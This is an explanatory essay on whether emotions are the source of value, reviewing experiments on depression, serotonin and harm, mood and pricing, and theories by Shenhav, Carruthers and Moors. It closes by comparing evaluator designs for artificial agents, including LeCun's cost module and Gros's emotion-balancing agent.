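Tasks that require effort let researchers study people's goals without relying on what people say about them. In one that Michael Treadway and colleagues introduced in 2009, people repeatedly choose between an easy job and a hard one. The easy job is 30 button presses with the index finger in seven seconds, for $1. The hard one is 100 presses with the little finger of the weaker hand in 21 seconds, for between $1.24 and $4.30. Before each choice, people see whether a completed job has a 12%, 50% or 88% chance of paying out. In 2012 Treadway's group reported that depressed patients chose the hard job less often than healthy people. The patients' choices also depended less on the amount of money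 offered and the chance of getting it.

That is still some way from showing that money had lost value for them. In simplified form, a person should take the hard job when the following number is above zero:

advantage of the hard job = chance of payment × weight on money × extra money − cost of the extra effort

Suppose the hard job pays $4, which is $3 more than the easy job, and the chance of payment is 50%. If the person gives money a weight of 1 and subtracts 1 for the extra effort, the hard job's advantage is 0.5 × 1 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the person takes it. If depression halves the weight on money, the advantage falls to −0.25. If depression instead raises the amount subtracted for effort to 1.6, the advantage is −0.1. It is also −0.1 if the only change is that the person believes the chance of payment is 30%. The person picks the easy job in all three cases, but cares less about money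 only in the first.

The patients responded less to the size of the reward, which points towards the first explanation. If effort only felt harder to them, an extra dollar should have mattered to them as much as to anyone else. But poor concentration, which is common in depression, could produce the same pattern. Most later experiments, though not all, have found the same reluctance to work for rewards.

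When a depression lifts, interest in goals usually returns, but a drug can relieve low mood without restoring much enthusiasm. In a 2017 survey by Guy Goodwin and colleagues, 46% of 669 people taking antidepressants reported some emotional blunting, which could be a side effect of the drugs or a remaining symptom of the illness. In behavioural activation, a talking therapy, patients schedule activities they used to care about without waiting until they want to do them. In a British trial of 440 adults that David Richards and colleagues published in 2016, it worked about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy, which concentrates more on changing beliefs. Like the rats that had to taste a drink in a new bodily state before its value changed, a recovering patient may need to go back to choir practice before singing becomes attractive again. This is speculative, because the trial measured symptoms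 of depression and not the value of particular goals.

Depressed people seldom approve of their own indifference. Many miss caring about their work or their children, and seek treatment partly to get that back. A person who wants to care about something again hasn't fully stopped valuing it, which counts against treating depression as proof that people lose their goals when they lose their feelings.

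### The price of an electric shock

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, changed people's brain chemistry for a few hours and measured how they valued harm. They gave healthy volunteers a drug or a placebo without telling them which. In the first experiment, 89 people took a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of the chemical messenger serotonin. In the second, 86 people took a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa.

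Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the volunteer. The shocks, which were painful but tolerable, went sometimes to the volunteer and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out, so volunteers had a reason to answer honestly.

The researchers fitted a model to these choices. Leaving out a term for people's extra dislike of losses, it is

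value of an offer = (1 − h) × extra money − h × extra shocks

where h, between 0 and 1, is the weight on avoiding harm. A person breaks even at a price of h / (1 − h) per shock. With money in pounds, an h of 0.26 gives a price of about 35p, and an h of 0.375 gives 60p. Someone offered £5 to take ten more shocks would accept at the lower weight and refuse at the higher one.

| Who received the shocks | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram |
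|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

Citalopram raised the price people asked by well over half, both for shocking themselves and for shocking a stranger. Over the whole session, people on the drug gave themselves about 30 fewer shocks than people on placebo, and gave the stranger about 35 fewer. Levodopa had a smaller effect. People on placebo asked for more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, as they had in Crockett's earlier work, but this difference disappeared on levodopa. People on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on placebo.

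Crockett and colleagues ruled out several explanations other than value. Neither drug changed how strong a shock had to be before it hurt. To check for impulsiveness, they had people press a button to add shocks in some trials and to remove them in others. A drug that only made people slower to act would have reduced shocks only in the trials where pressing added them, but citalopram reduced them in both. Everyone could see the number of shocks and the amount of money, so there was little room for beliefs to differ when people were choosing for themselves. Beliefs could still have affected their choices for the stranger. The researchers suggest that levodopa may have made people less uncertain about how badly a shock would hurt someone else, and so less cautious on the stranger's behalf.

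This is the best evidence so far that changing brain chemistry can change a value while leaving nearly everything else in place. It is also a problem for the strong version of the hypothesis, because citalopram increased the weight on harm without a matching change in reported feeling. The volunteers rated their feelings on 16 scales before and after the task. Those on citalopram felt slightly more "feeble", "troubled" and "incompetent", but the differences were small enough to be chance and didn't explain the change in choices. LeDoux would expect this result if inherited circuits can set values without producing emotions. A defender of the strong version could answer that the relevant feeling was the brief dread of each shock, which a questionnaire about general mood would miss.

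There was only one experiment per drug, and the levodopa result was statistically weak (p = 0.04). The volunteers took a single dose, while patients take citalopram for weeks, so the effects may differ. Since the volunteers chose only while the drug was active, the results can't show whether they would have stood by their choices the next day.

### Sad shoppers

The best-known experiment on mood and value is *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), by Lerner, Small and Loewenstein. They showed 199 people, mostly students, one of three film clips, each about four minutes long: a boy watching his mentor die, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on a coral reef. The participants then took part in what they thought was a separate study about prices. Half already owned a set of highlighter pens and chose whether to keep or sell it at each of 28 prices from $0.50 to $14. The others chose between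 receiving the set and receiving cash, for each of the same amounts.

People usually ask more for something they own than they would give up to get it. Among those who had watched the fish, owners valued the pens at $4.80 and non-owners at $3.70. Disgust lowered both figures and removed the gap. Sadness lowered the owners' price but raised the non-owners' price, so sad people valued the pens more if they didn't own them.

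Sadness gives people no reason to think that a highlighter works better, so a change in beliefs is an unlikely explanation. Lerner and her colleagues proposed that each emotion brings its own goal. Sadness makes people want to change their circumstances, which they can do by selling what they have or acquiring something new. Disgust makes them want to get rid of what they have and avoid taking in anything new. If this is right, the mood gave people a new goal, and the highlighters were a means of achieving it.

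The sadness result has been replicated once. In *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018) showed 111 students a sad film or a nature film and then offered them a water bottle. The sad students valued it at $6.42 and the others at $5.35. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 in the original study. Combining the two studies gives 0.43, with a wide plausible range of 0.12 to 0.77, and Lerner worked on both. *Misery Is Not Miserly*, a related experiment with real money, found that sadness raised spending only in people who were focused on themselves.

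The evidence for disgust is weaker. The supplement to a later replication of *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* reports that disgust had no effect on prices. It also reports that the wish to change one's circumstances correlated about as strongly with disgust (0.51) as with sadness (0.48), which casts doubt on the idea that each emotion has its own goal. Other experiments had suggested that disgust makes people behave less ethically, but *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior* (2021) repeated three of them with 1,239 people and found no effect in any.

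Larger studies have also failed to find that moods change people's willingness to take risks. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports an experiment on 7,000 people, by far the largest of its kind. Film clips made the participants happy, calm, afraid, sad or angry, much as the researchers intended. They then made risky choices for real money, and none of the moods made a detectable difference compared with watching no film. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, did find that moods affected how people valued lotteries, but only in men, and an effect found in only one subgroup is often due to chance.

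Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, help to locate the effect that remains. They repeated three well-known studies with 780 Americans, comparing people by how fearful, angry or happy they tended to be. As the original theory predicts, these tendencies were linked to how optimistic people were about the future overall. They were not linked in the predicted way to people's preference for risk. That pattern fits emotions that go with different forecasts and leave people's values much as they were. (It also concerns lasting temperament, so it can't show that the emotion caused the optimism.)

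Participants in most of these experiments couldn't endorse or disown the effect of their mood, because they didn't know about it. In the highlighter study, no participant guessed that the films were meant to influence prices.

### How far to trust mood experiments

Many of the positive results had p-values just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The water-bottle result had a p-value of 0.04. If the true effect were exactly as large as the one Garg and colleagues observed, an identical new study would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of reaching significance. One such result isn't unusual, but a literature full of them suggests that many studies without significant results went unpublished.

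In 2025 M. D. Soto and Ulrich Schimmack looked for this problem across emotion research with a method called z-curve. It converts each p-value into a z-score, which measures how far a result lies from zero effect. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, and stronger results have higher scores. If researchers run well-powered studies and publish all of them, the scores should spread smoothly across 1.96, with many well above it. Many scores just above 1.96 and few just below it suggest selective publication. From the distribution of the significant z-scores, z-curve estimates how many of those results would replicate. It also estimates the expected discovery rate, which is the share of all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones, that would have been significant.

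In 2026 Jolynn Pek and colleagues challenged z-curve with simulations showing that it can overestimate the expected discovery rate if researchers also favour large significant effects over small ones. Schimmack and Soto (2026), in *A Response to Pek et al.'s Commentary on Z-Curve*, accept this, but reply that rival methods have the same weakness and that there is little evidence of researchers selecting in this way. The objection also does little to defend emotion research, because if z-curve overestimates the discovery rate, researchers have left even more failed studies unpublished than Soto and Schimmack thought.

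Schimmack and Soto add that meta-analyses substantially exaggerate effects when they don't correct for selection. The pooled correlation of 0.22 between fear and avoiding risk may well be too high for this reason. This is less of a concern for the Parkinson's findings, because the effects are large, appear in several countries and tend to fade when patients stop the drug. Failed mood experiments are still only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the moods were brief and unrelated to the choice.

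## Is feeling the source of all value, or can goals and reasoning come first?

The strong version of the hypothesis is mainly about feelings that come from the options themselves, such as a writer's dread of missing a deadline. It is less about the moods that psychologists induce, which have little to do with the choices people then make. Shenhav argues that the feelings options produce are the only kind of value that drives people's choices. Many emotion researchers think the opposite, that the writer dreads missing the deadline because she already wants to meet it.

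### The affective gradient hypothesis

Shenhav starts from the situations a person can be in or think about, which he calls states. Eating lunch is a state, and so is winning a grant. In his theory every state carries some affect, and people feel it when they remember or imagine the state as well as when they are in it. They can have several states in mind at once, and a state that seems near or likely produces a stronger feeling than one that seems remote. People then do whatever makes the pleasant states more likely and the unpleasant ones less likely. (In mathematics, a gradient gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest.)

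His main example is a person writing a grant application. She has in mind missing the deadline, submitting on time, winning the money, her growing hunger and an unread email. Winning may matter most to her career, but it is distant and uncertain, so the thought of submitting may move her more. In simplified form, each state she has in mind adds to the pull of an action:

pull = change in the state's probability × how the state feels × how vivid it is

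Suppose an hour of writing would cut the chance of missing the deadline by 0.3, and missing it would feel like −10. If that thought is fully vivid (1), writing has a pull of −0.3 × −10 × 1 = 3. A snack would certainly relieve her hunger, and the relief would feel like 4, but it is only half as vivid, so the snack has a pull of 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2. She keeps writing. An hour later the vividness of the relief has risen to 0.9, the snack's pull is 3.6, and she goes to the kitchen. (The formula and numbers are only an illustration. Shenhav thinks feelings may push on actions in parallel, without the brain ever adding them up.)

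She never decided that food ranked above work. On this theory, goals don't direct behaviour, and "Her goal is to finish the application" describes what her feelings are pulling her toward at the moment.

The theory is attractive because it explains how people come to have one goal rather than another, which most models leave open. Shenhav calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, the little man in the head who made the decisions in older theories. Expected reward can't fully explain the choice, because how rewarding something is depends partly on the goals a person already has. In a laboratory experiment, a student asked which of two shapes is larger could press buttons at random or walk out. Most models assume that she adopts the experimenter's goal, whereas Shenhav argues that she adopts it because she expects to feel bad if she does the task badly.

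The four rival accounts of feeling would each explain the writer's dread differently:

| Role of feeling | What the dread does |
|---|---|
| Registers value | It reflects how much she has at stake, but has no effect of its own |
| Teaches value | The misery of missing an earlier deadline taught her to value meeting this one |
| Feeds into value | She weighs it along with other considerations, such as her salary |
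| Drives a rival system | It makes her avoid the application against her better judgment |

All four assume that people also have some kind of value that isn't a feeling. Shenhav objects that nobody has explained how the brain works out such a value or weighs it against feelings. The objection is fair, but the lack of an explanation is poor evidence that the brain doesn't do this.

Shenhav's own theory is hard to tell apart from its rivals, because every prediction would stay the same if "how the state feels" in the formula were replaced with "how much the state is worth". The theory therefore needs an independent measure of feeling, and Shenhav does expect measured feelings to predict choices better than the objective size of a reward does.

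People also differ in which feelings they seek. Some go skiing for elation, while others go hiking for serenity. Shenhav suggests that they may have learned these preferences from experience, or that each person may have a separate setting that makes some feelings more attractive than others. Such a setting would be a goal that feelings don't explain.

### What feelings represent

Carruthers also thinks that feelings guide intuitive choices, but he thinks they carry information about the world. He holds that valence represents adaptive value, which is roughly how good or bad something tends to be for survival and reproduction. Feelings follow from appraisals, which are often automatic and unconscious judgments of what something means for the person. Natural selection fixed the appraisal of some things, such as injury, food during hunger, and other people's admiration. Learning extends these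 appraisals to whatever predicts those things. Positive valence therefore tends to occur with things that have positive adaptive value, much as a thermometer's reading varies with temperature. Valence influences decisions because it carries this information. According to several leading philosophical theories of representation, this correlation and its role in decisions are enough for valence to represent adaptive value.

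The main rival theory treats valence as a command about one's own experience, either "more of this!" or "less of this!". If such commands lay behind every decision, people would only ever seek certain experiences for themselves. Carruthers points out that people often can't help staring at a gruesome accident, even though a "less of this!" command should make them look away. He adds that brain studies find valence mainly outside the regions that plan actions and keep goals active. If he is right, a woman who feels good at the thought of visiting her father is responding to something good about the visit rather than seeking the pleasant feeling.

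This theory supports the evolutionary part of the hypothesis, but it fits less well with the claim that feeling is the source of all value. If valence is a reading of value, an appraisal has already picked out what is good or bad before the feeling arises. Carruthers also thinks appraisals trigger urges directly. When a hiker meets a bear, the appraisal makes him start to back away, and it separately makes the fear unpleasant. Carruthers explains the split between wanting and liking this way. If some urges bypass valence, affect can't be the only thing that drives behaviour.

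### Recent tests of valence and value

Valence should follow how good something is if it is a reading of value, but it should follow changes in value if it is a learning signal, like the error in temporal-difference learning. Someone who expects £10 and gets it has something valuable, but the payment brings no change in value. The 2025 preprint *Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning* tested these ideas in three studies in which people learned that a cue predicted an outcome. Their feelings followed value rather than changes in value. Optimistic expectations could also make people feel better about what they got, whereas they would have felt worse if feelings only measured surprise. The result favours Carruthers's theory, but it can't show whether the feelings influenced anything, because a feeling that merely registers value would follow value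 just as closely.

Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, looked at what feelings do to later choices. In three experiments, people chose repeatedly between pairs of pictures that paid out small sums of money, and regularly rated how good or bad they felt. In simplified form, the researchers modelled the choices as

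attraction of a picture = weight on money × money it has paid + weight on feeling × feelings it has produced

with recent payouts counting for more.

The third experiment, with 421 people, was designed to separate the effect of feeling from the effect of money. In each round, people saw a box showing a win or loss of $2, then chose a picture. Half the time they received the amount in the box. The other half, they received the picture's payout, which was a gain of five cents, a loss of five cents or nothing. Getting five cents disappoints someone who has just missed winning $2, but relieves someone who has just escaped losing $2. The box had no connection with the pictures, yet people were less likely to choose a picture again if its payout had come when the box showed a win. They seem to have learned from how the payout felt as well as from its amount.

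| Experiment | Weight on money | Weight on feeling |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Second | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The design of each experiment affects which weight is larger. In the first two, some pictures paid better than others, while in the third all of them had the same odds, although the participants didn't know this. But money had its own influence in all three, and simulations suggested that this was not just because the ratings were a noisy measure of feeling. That counts against Shenhav's theory, in which feelings should account for all the value, and fits theories in which feeling is one influence among several. He could reply that a single scale from bad to good misses much of what people feel, a limitation that Parr and colleagues acknowledge.

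A more basic difficulty is that people's comparison of each payout with the box might determine both their rating and their next choice, with the feeling contributing nothing. Parr and colleagues answer that a comparison which determines how someone feels is an appraisal, and therefore part of the affective response, but this settles the matter by definition. Their better evidence is that the part of each rating not explained by the payouts, the box or people's expectations still predicted later choices, though the effect was small (0.11). Even this has another possible explanation, since someone who liked the look of a picture might both rate its payouts higher and choose it more often.

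In the doctoral dissertation *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, Parr (2026) brings together work on learning and conditioning and concludes that valence is a mental representation of value that guides behaviour alongside external rewards. This is close to Carruthers's view of what valence is, and it rejects the claim that valence alone guides behaviour.

An earlier study of brain activity also separates feeling from value. In *How bad becomes good*, Roberts, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2024) recorded students' brain waves with scalp electrodes (EEG), and their facial muscle activity, while the students made choices that drew on their feelings. In the researchers' model, a person first has a feeling and then gives it a weight that depends on the situation. Someone choosing a horror film, for example, might count fear in its favour. The researchers found that the brain produced the feeling before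 valuing it, and that the two processes had different neural signatures. People who weighted their feelings more flexibly differed from others only in the later process.

This favours the theory that feelings feed into value, because if the feeling were already the value, no second step would be needed. Shenhav could say that the horror fan's second step is another feeling, such as the expected thrill, but then the two processes should have looked more alike than they did. Other work points to similar divisions. Heffner, Frömer and colleagues, in *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, report different EEG signals for unexpected rewards and unexpected feelings. *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* describes brain-imaging studies that separated how much people liked a set of options from the process of choosing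 between them.

The hardest result for Shenhav's theory comes from research on how people learn to predict their own feelings. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) measured the gap between how more than 6,000 people expected to feel and how they then felt. The gap shrank with practice, but only when people had been reporting their feelings. The size of the gap was often correlated with people's choices in social tasks such as giving or stealing money, but its shrinking over time was not. If people choose by predicting how they will feel, better predictions ought to affect their choices. The study is also a reason for caution about experiments that ask for constant ratings, such as the picture experiments, whose participants may have relied on their feelings more than usual because researchers kept asking about them.

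### Emotions that depend on goals

Appraisal theories put goals first. The psychologist Richard Lazarus, who helped develop them, held that an event causes an emotion because the person judges that it helps or harms something they care about. A late goal in a football match delights one set of fans and dismays the other because they want different teams to win. A five-cent payout could please the people choosing pictures only because they had taken on the goal of winning money. Carruthers accepts this part of the theory, and says that progress towards a goal produces positive valence and obstacles produce negative valence.

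In the psychologist Agnes Moors's goal-directed theory, a cycle begins when a person detects a gap between how things are and how she wants them to be. She can act to change the situation, change her goal, or reinterpret what happened. She leans towards the option with the best expected result, given how much she values each outcome and how likely it is. The result of what she does starts the next cycle. Suppose a colleague takes the credit for a woman's work. She could complain to her manager, decide that credit doesn't matter, or conclude that the colleague made an innocent mistake. If complaining seems best, her heart pounds as she prepares to do it, and she calls the episode anger. On Moors's theory, anger is a name for an ordinary goal-directed process when something important is at stake, rather than a separate force that makes her complain.

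Moors concludes that science can do without emotion as a category, a position philosophers call eliminativism. In her *Author Reply* (*Emotion Review*, 2026), she responds to five commentaries on her theory. Stussi and colleagues emphasise epistemic goals, the goals of finding things out, which might help the theory explain curiosity. Scarantino, Bonard, Pacherie and Prinz resist the eliminativist conclusion. Moors maintains that goal-directed cycles explain most of what people call emotions.

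Scarantino has argued in earlier work that emotions give certain actions priority over a person's other plans. For example, an angry woman might shout at her colleague even though she expects to regret it. Moors can say that the woman was shouting to serve another goal, restoring her status. But if Moors can always find another goal to explain what someone did, her theory becomes as hard to refute as Shenhav's does when he can always find another feeling.

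Putting goals first also leaves open where goals come from. A man fears losing his job because he wants to keep it, and he wants to keep it because he needs the money. If he keeps giving reasons, he will reach something he values for no further reason. As with Batali and Grundy's argument about evaluation, not every goal in this chain can be learned. The goals-first view therefore needs some inherited goals, such as avoiding injury, but it doesn't require people to *feel* their value. Shenhav could accept that this man's fear follows from his wish to keep the job and still insist that the chain ends in feelings.

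### Can reasoning revise goals?

Hume thought that reasoning changes what people want only by correcting their beliefs. Pollock gives it a larger role. He always enjoys skiing, but knowing this doesn't make him want to go, and he regards that as a failure of rationality. People can also be wrong about what they like. The woman who longed for foreign travel might spend years telling people that she loves it before noticing that she never enjoys her trips. She then has good reason to revise both her desire to travel and her belief that she likes it.

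Reasoning can also assign a value to something a person has never experienced. Even if only 300 yes-or-no facts mattered to someone, they could combine in about 10^90 ways, more than the estimated number of particles in the universe and too many for anyone to store a ranking of them. Pollock suggests that people instead store values for separate features and normally add them up, with exceptions for combinations such as ice cream after a pickle. A woman considering a job abroad might give 5 to the salary, 3 to learning a language and −6 to living far from her father, for a total of 2. If she then remembers that the job would also mean working most weekends, which she rates at −4, the total drops to −2 and she no longer wants the job, even though she values each feature the same as before.

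In Pollock's account, the values of the features still come from feeling. People learn how much a feature tends to change their total satisfaction with their situation over time. This satisfaction is the final standard of value, except when it rests on a false belief. To explain the exception, Pollock borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a machine that can give people any experience they like without their knowing that it isn't real. The machine could convince Pollock that he had discovered a unified theory of physics, and he would be delighted. But he wants to discover the theory, and merely thinking he had would not satisfy that wish. He concludes that the value of a situation is how much a person would like it if they knew the truth about it, which is a feeling they may never actually have.

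The experience machine is a problem for Shenhav too. If people choose whatever will make them feel best, they should want to use it. He could reply that people are put off because the idea of being deceived feels bad now. But then choices depend on how people feel when they imagine an outcome, not on how they expect to feel once it happens. This version of his theory is more plausible, because people often care about things they will never experience. A father who buys life insurance knows that he won't be there to enjoy his family's security. Carruthers's theory handles this case easily, because the father's good feeling represents the security as good, and the security is what he wants.

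Experiments on reappraisal, which means thinking about something differently in order to feel differently about it, show that reasoning can affect feelings. Beliefs alone can do this too. Carruthers cites evidence that wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good, and that a smell is less pleasant to people who think it is body odour. Reappraisal can also affect decisions. When people make choices, they usually give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain. In 2009 Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues had people gamble for real money and, in some rounds, think like a trader who treats each bet as one of many. Thinking this way reduced the difference in weight, as well as how strongly participants' skin responded to losses compared with gains.

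The gamblers' beliefs about the odds had not changed, so their way of thinking seems to have altered how much the losses mattered. It may have changed how the losses felt, and through that how much they mattered, as Shenhav would expect. Or it may have changed how much they mattered directly, with the feelings following. The researchers measured the skin's response after each result, so we can't tell from the readings which came first. A better test would be to see whether reappraisal still changes people's choices when it fails to change their feelings.

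### Acting on principle

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a kind man whose own sorrows have left him with no sympathy for others. He still helps people in need because he believes it is his duty. Similarly, a juror may vote to acquit a man who disgusts her because the evidence against him is weak. Both people seem to value something that their strongest feelings give them no reason to pursue.

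Shenhav would say that letting the man go feels bad to the juror, but convicting someone on weak evidence would feel worse. He describes generosity in the same way, as a conflict between the bad feeling of giving up money and the good feeling of thinking about the people it will help. The stronger and more vivid feeling determines the choice, so he sees no need for a separate rational self that overrules emotion. Kant also thought that moral action involves a feeling, which he called respect, but he believed that reason produces it. Finding a feeling in the juror therefore wouldn't show whether it caused her commitment to the principle or resulted from it.

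Heimer, Kron and Hertz, in *Temporal dynamics of the semantic versus affective representations of valence*, distinguish stored knowledge that something is good or bad from the feeling it evokes. A juror might know that convicting on weak evidence is wrong and act on that knowledge while feeling very little. To test whether this is possible, researchers could measure people's feelings about a set of moral and selfish options, then give them a drug that dulls emotion without impairing reasoning. If Shenhav is right, people should become less willing to make sacrifices for their principles as the feelings behind those principles fade. If selfish options became less tempting but people still acted on their principles, stored knowledge would seem to be enough.

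Two existing studies provide some evidence against Shenhav's view. Schmidt's patients with damage to the basal ganglia could still follow instructions even though money no longer motivated them, and citalopram made volunteers more reluctant to shock a stranger without a matching change in their mood. Neither study is decisive, because nobody measured how the patients felt about following instructions or how the volunteers felt as they considered each shock. Shenhav lists it as an open question whether some rule-guided behaviour can continue without affect.

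### When goals and emotions shape each other

Goals and feelings could each come first at different times. People feel good about progress towards goals they already have, and good feelings strengthen the goals that produce them, as incentive learning and the picture experiments suggest. A simple model joins the two effects in a loop:

feeling = s × (b + c × strength of the goal)

new strength = old strength + r × (feeling − old strength)

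Here b is how pleasant the activity is whether or not the person has the goal, and c is how much the pleasure depends on already having the goal. The variable s is the sensitivity of the emotional system, and r sets how fast the person learns. If nothing else changes, the goal settles at a strength of s × b / (1 − s × c).

Take the woman who has to choose between overdue work and a visit to her father. Finishing the work is satisfying mainly because she wanted to get it done, while her father's company is pleasant in itself. Let b be 4.2 and c be 0.5 for the work, and let b be 6 and c be 0.25 for the visits. With s at 1, the work settles at 8.4 and the visits at 8. Now suppose an illness halves s, so that everything she does feels half as good as it otherwise would. With r at 0.1, her goals change as follows:

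| Times she has done each since the change | Strength of work goal | Strength of visiting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Long run | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The visits overtake the work after 14 rounds, even though the illness dulled her response to both by the same proportion. As the work goal weakens, finishing work becomes less satisfying, which weakens the goal further. The visits depend less on this effect. So a uniform loss of feeling, which would leave the order of a person's goals alone at first, can change it over time. (The numbers are invented, and different ones could leave the order as it was. The model also omits reasoning, which might keep a goal going through a promise or a principle.)

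The three views make different predictions about what happens if only emotion changes. On Shenhav's theory, a person's priorities should shift as soon as imagined outcomes feel different. If goals come first, people should feel less but still want the same things. In the loop model, established goals should weaken gradually as the person pursues them and finds them less rewarding. Goals the person never acts on should keep their old strength. When the feelings return, the weakened goals should also recover slowly.

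The loop model fits the slow recovery of Parkinson's patients who stopped taking dopamine agonists, and EVR's continued pursuit of money and marriage after his operation. But habit could explain some of this. Within hours, citalopram also changed the price people put on a shock, which is too fast for repeated experience to be the whole explanation. A more direct test would be to have people rank their goals before they start a drug that blunts emotion and every few weeks afterwards, and to record which goals they had acted on. If the loop model is right, those goals should weaken first.

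## Does an artificial agent need an equivalent of emotion to evaluate goals?

Nobody can reduce a person's emotions without affecting the rest of the mind, but engineers can do something close to this with an artificial agent because they know where its values come from and can change one part at a time. Researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to evaluate outcomes, some modeled more closely on emotion than others.

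| Design | Where value comes from | Closest thing to an emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility function | A rule the designer wrote | None |
| Learned value function | Rewards the agent has received | The reward, or the forecast of it |
| LeCun's cost module | Built-in discomfort and a learned forecast of it | Both |
| Gros's time allocation model | A preferred mix of emotional states | The states, and the mix |

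### Four ways to build an evaluator

A fixed utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot assigns a score of 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and −20 to a breakdown on the road. When the battery is low, setting out at once carries a 30% risk of a breakdown, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. Recharging first makes the parcel late but removes the risk, so it is worth 4, and the robot recharges. When the battery is full, the robot sets out. Only its forecast has changed, though an onlooker might think it had been nervous about its battery. To change what the robot values, someone has to edit the scores. If the designer changes the score for a breakdown to −5,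 setting out on a low battery is worth 5.5, so the robot sets out without recharging.

This robot ranks outcomes without anything like an emotion. Its weakness is that the designer has to anticipate everything that matters.

An agent with a learned value function needs less foresight from its designer because it learns to predict rewards from experience, as in temporal-difference learning. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for each delivery and 4 for each hour spent sorting parcels, and has learned these values. An engineer then resets the learned value of deliveries to 2 but leaves the reward unchanged. The robot now prefers sorting, and if it never makes another delivery, the error will remain. But if it still makes occasional deliveries, each one corrects part of the error, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the old preference returns after three deliveries. Cutting the *reward* for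 deliveries to 2 has a lasting effect, because the robot's predictions will fall to match it.

If emotions resemble the reward, changing them should permanently change a person's goals, whereas if they resemble the forecast, experience should gradually undo the change. Engineers haven't agreed on which they resemble. Some have treated the reward itself as the emotion. Others have treated a forecast of good outcomes as hope and a forecast of bad ones as fear, or an outcome better than the forecast as joy. In some of these systems, the emotion only shows human observers how the learning is going, so removing it wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

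Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design in 2022 that has a place for both kinds of emotion. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* describes its cost module, which produces a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in rule. Engineers hard-wire this part, and no amount of training changes it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In simplified form:

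discomfort of a situation = intrinsic cost now + critic's forecast of intrinsic cost to come

LeCun's agent uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and looks for actions that keep its discomfort low over the long run. He compares pain, pleasure and hunger to the agent's intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to its critic's forecasts.

If an engineer erased the critic, a robot of this kind would still register a flat battery as bad, but it would no longer avoid the steep road that drains it. The Iowa group described its gambling patients in much the same way: they minded losing money but did not steer away from future losses. Changing the intrinsic cost would change what the robot ultimately pursues. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, though a separate module can adjust the cost module to suit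 the task at hand. Steven Byrnes has objected that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make such an agent treat people well.

The physicist Claudius Gros gives emotion the most central role. His paper *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (2021) asks how an agent that can play several games should decide which to play next. After each game, the agent classifies the experience. A game is boring if the agent's estimated chance of winning stayed high throughout, say above 70%. It is challenging if that chance dropped dangerously low for a while, or if many positions offered a wide choice of promising moves. Winning is satisfying, especially in a complex game. Over time, the agent learns how often each game produces each kind of experience.

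The agent also has what Gros calls a character, a set of target frequencies for the emotional states. It divides its time among the activities so that its overall experience comes as close as possible to its character. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

mismatch = sum over the emotional states of P × log(P / p)

where P is the target frequency of a state and p is how often the agent actually experiences it. The mismatch is zero when the two sets are identical. Here is an invented example:

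| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character (target) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Go | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The mismatch is 0.157 if the agent plays only chess, 0.097 if it plays only Go, and zero if it divides its time equally between them. If an engineer then raises the target for challenge to 0.4 and lowers the other two to 0.45 and 0.15, the agent's best mix becomes three games of Go for every game of chess. The agent's knowledge of both games hasn't changed, which makes this the clearest artificial counterpart of the hypothesis about people.

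A run of bad luck can also shift the agent's choices for a while. Gros defines an emotional drive as the target frequency of a state minus its recent frequency. If the agent's target for challenging games is 0.3 but only one of its last ten games was challenging, its drive for challenge is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and it can choose Go to make up the shortfall. The drive works like hunger, but for a kind of experience instead of food.

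In the other three designs, the agent tries to maximize or minimize something. Gros's agent aims for a balance of emotional states, and the one in the example seeks out boredom a fifth of the time. He also considers agents that earn credits for winning. Credits from activities that suit the agent's character could count for more, or the wish to earn credits could become another emotional state with its own target.

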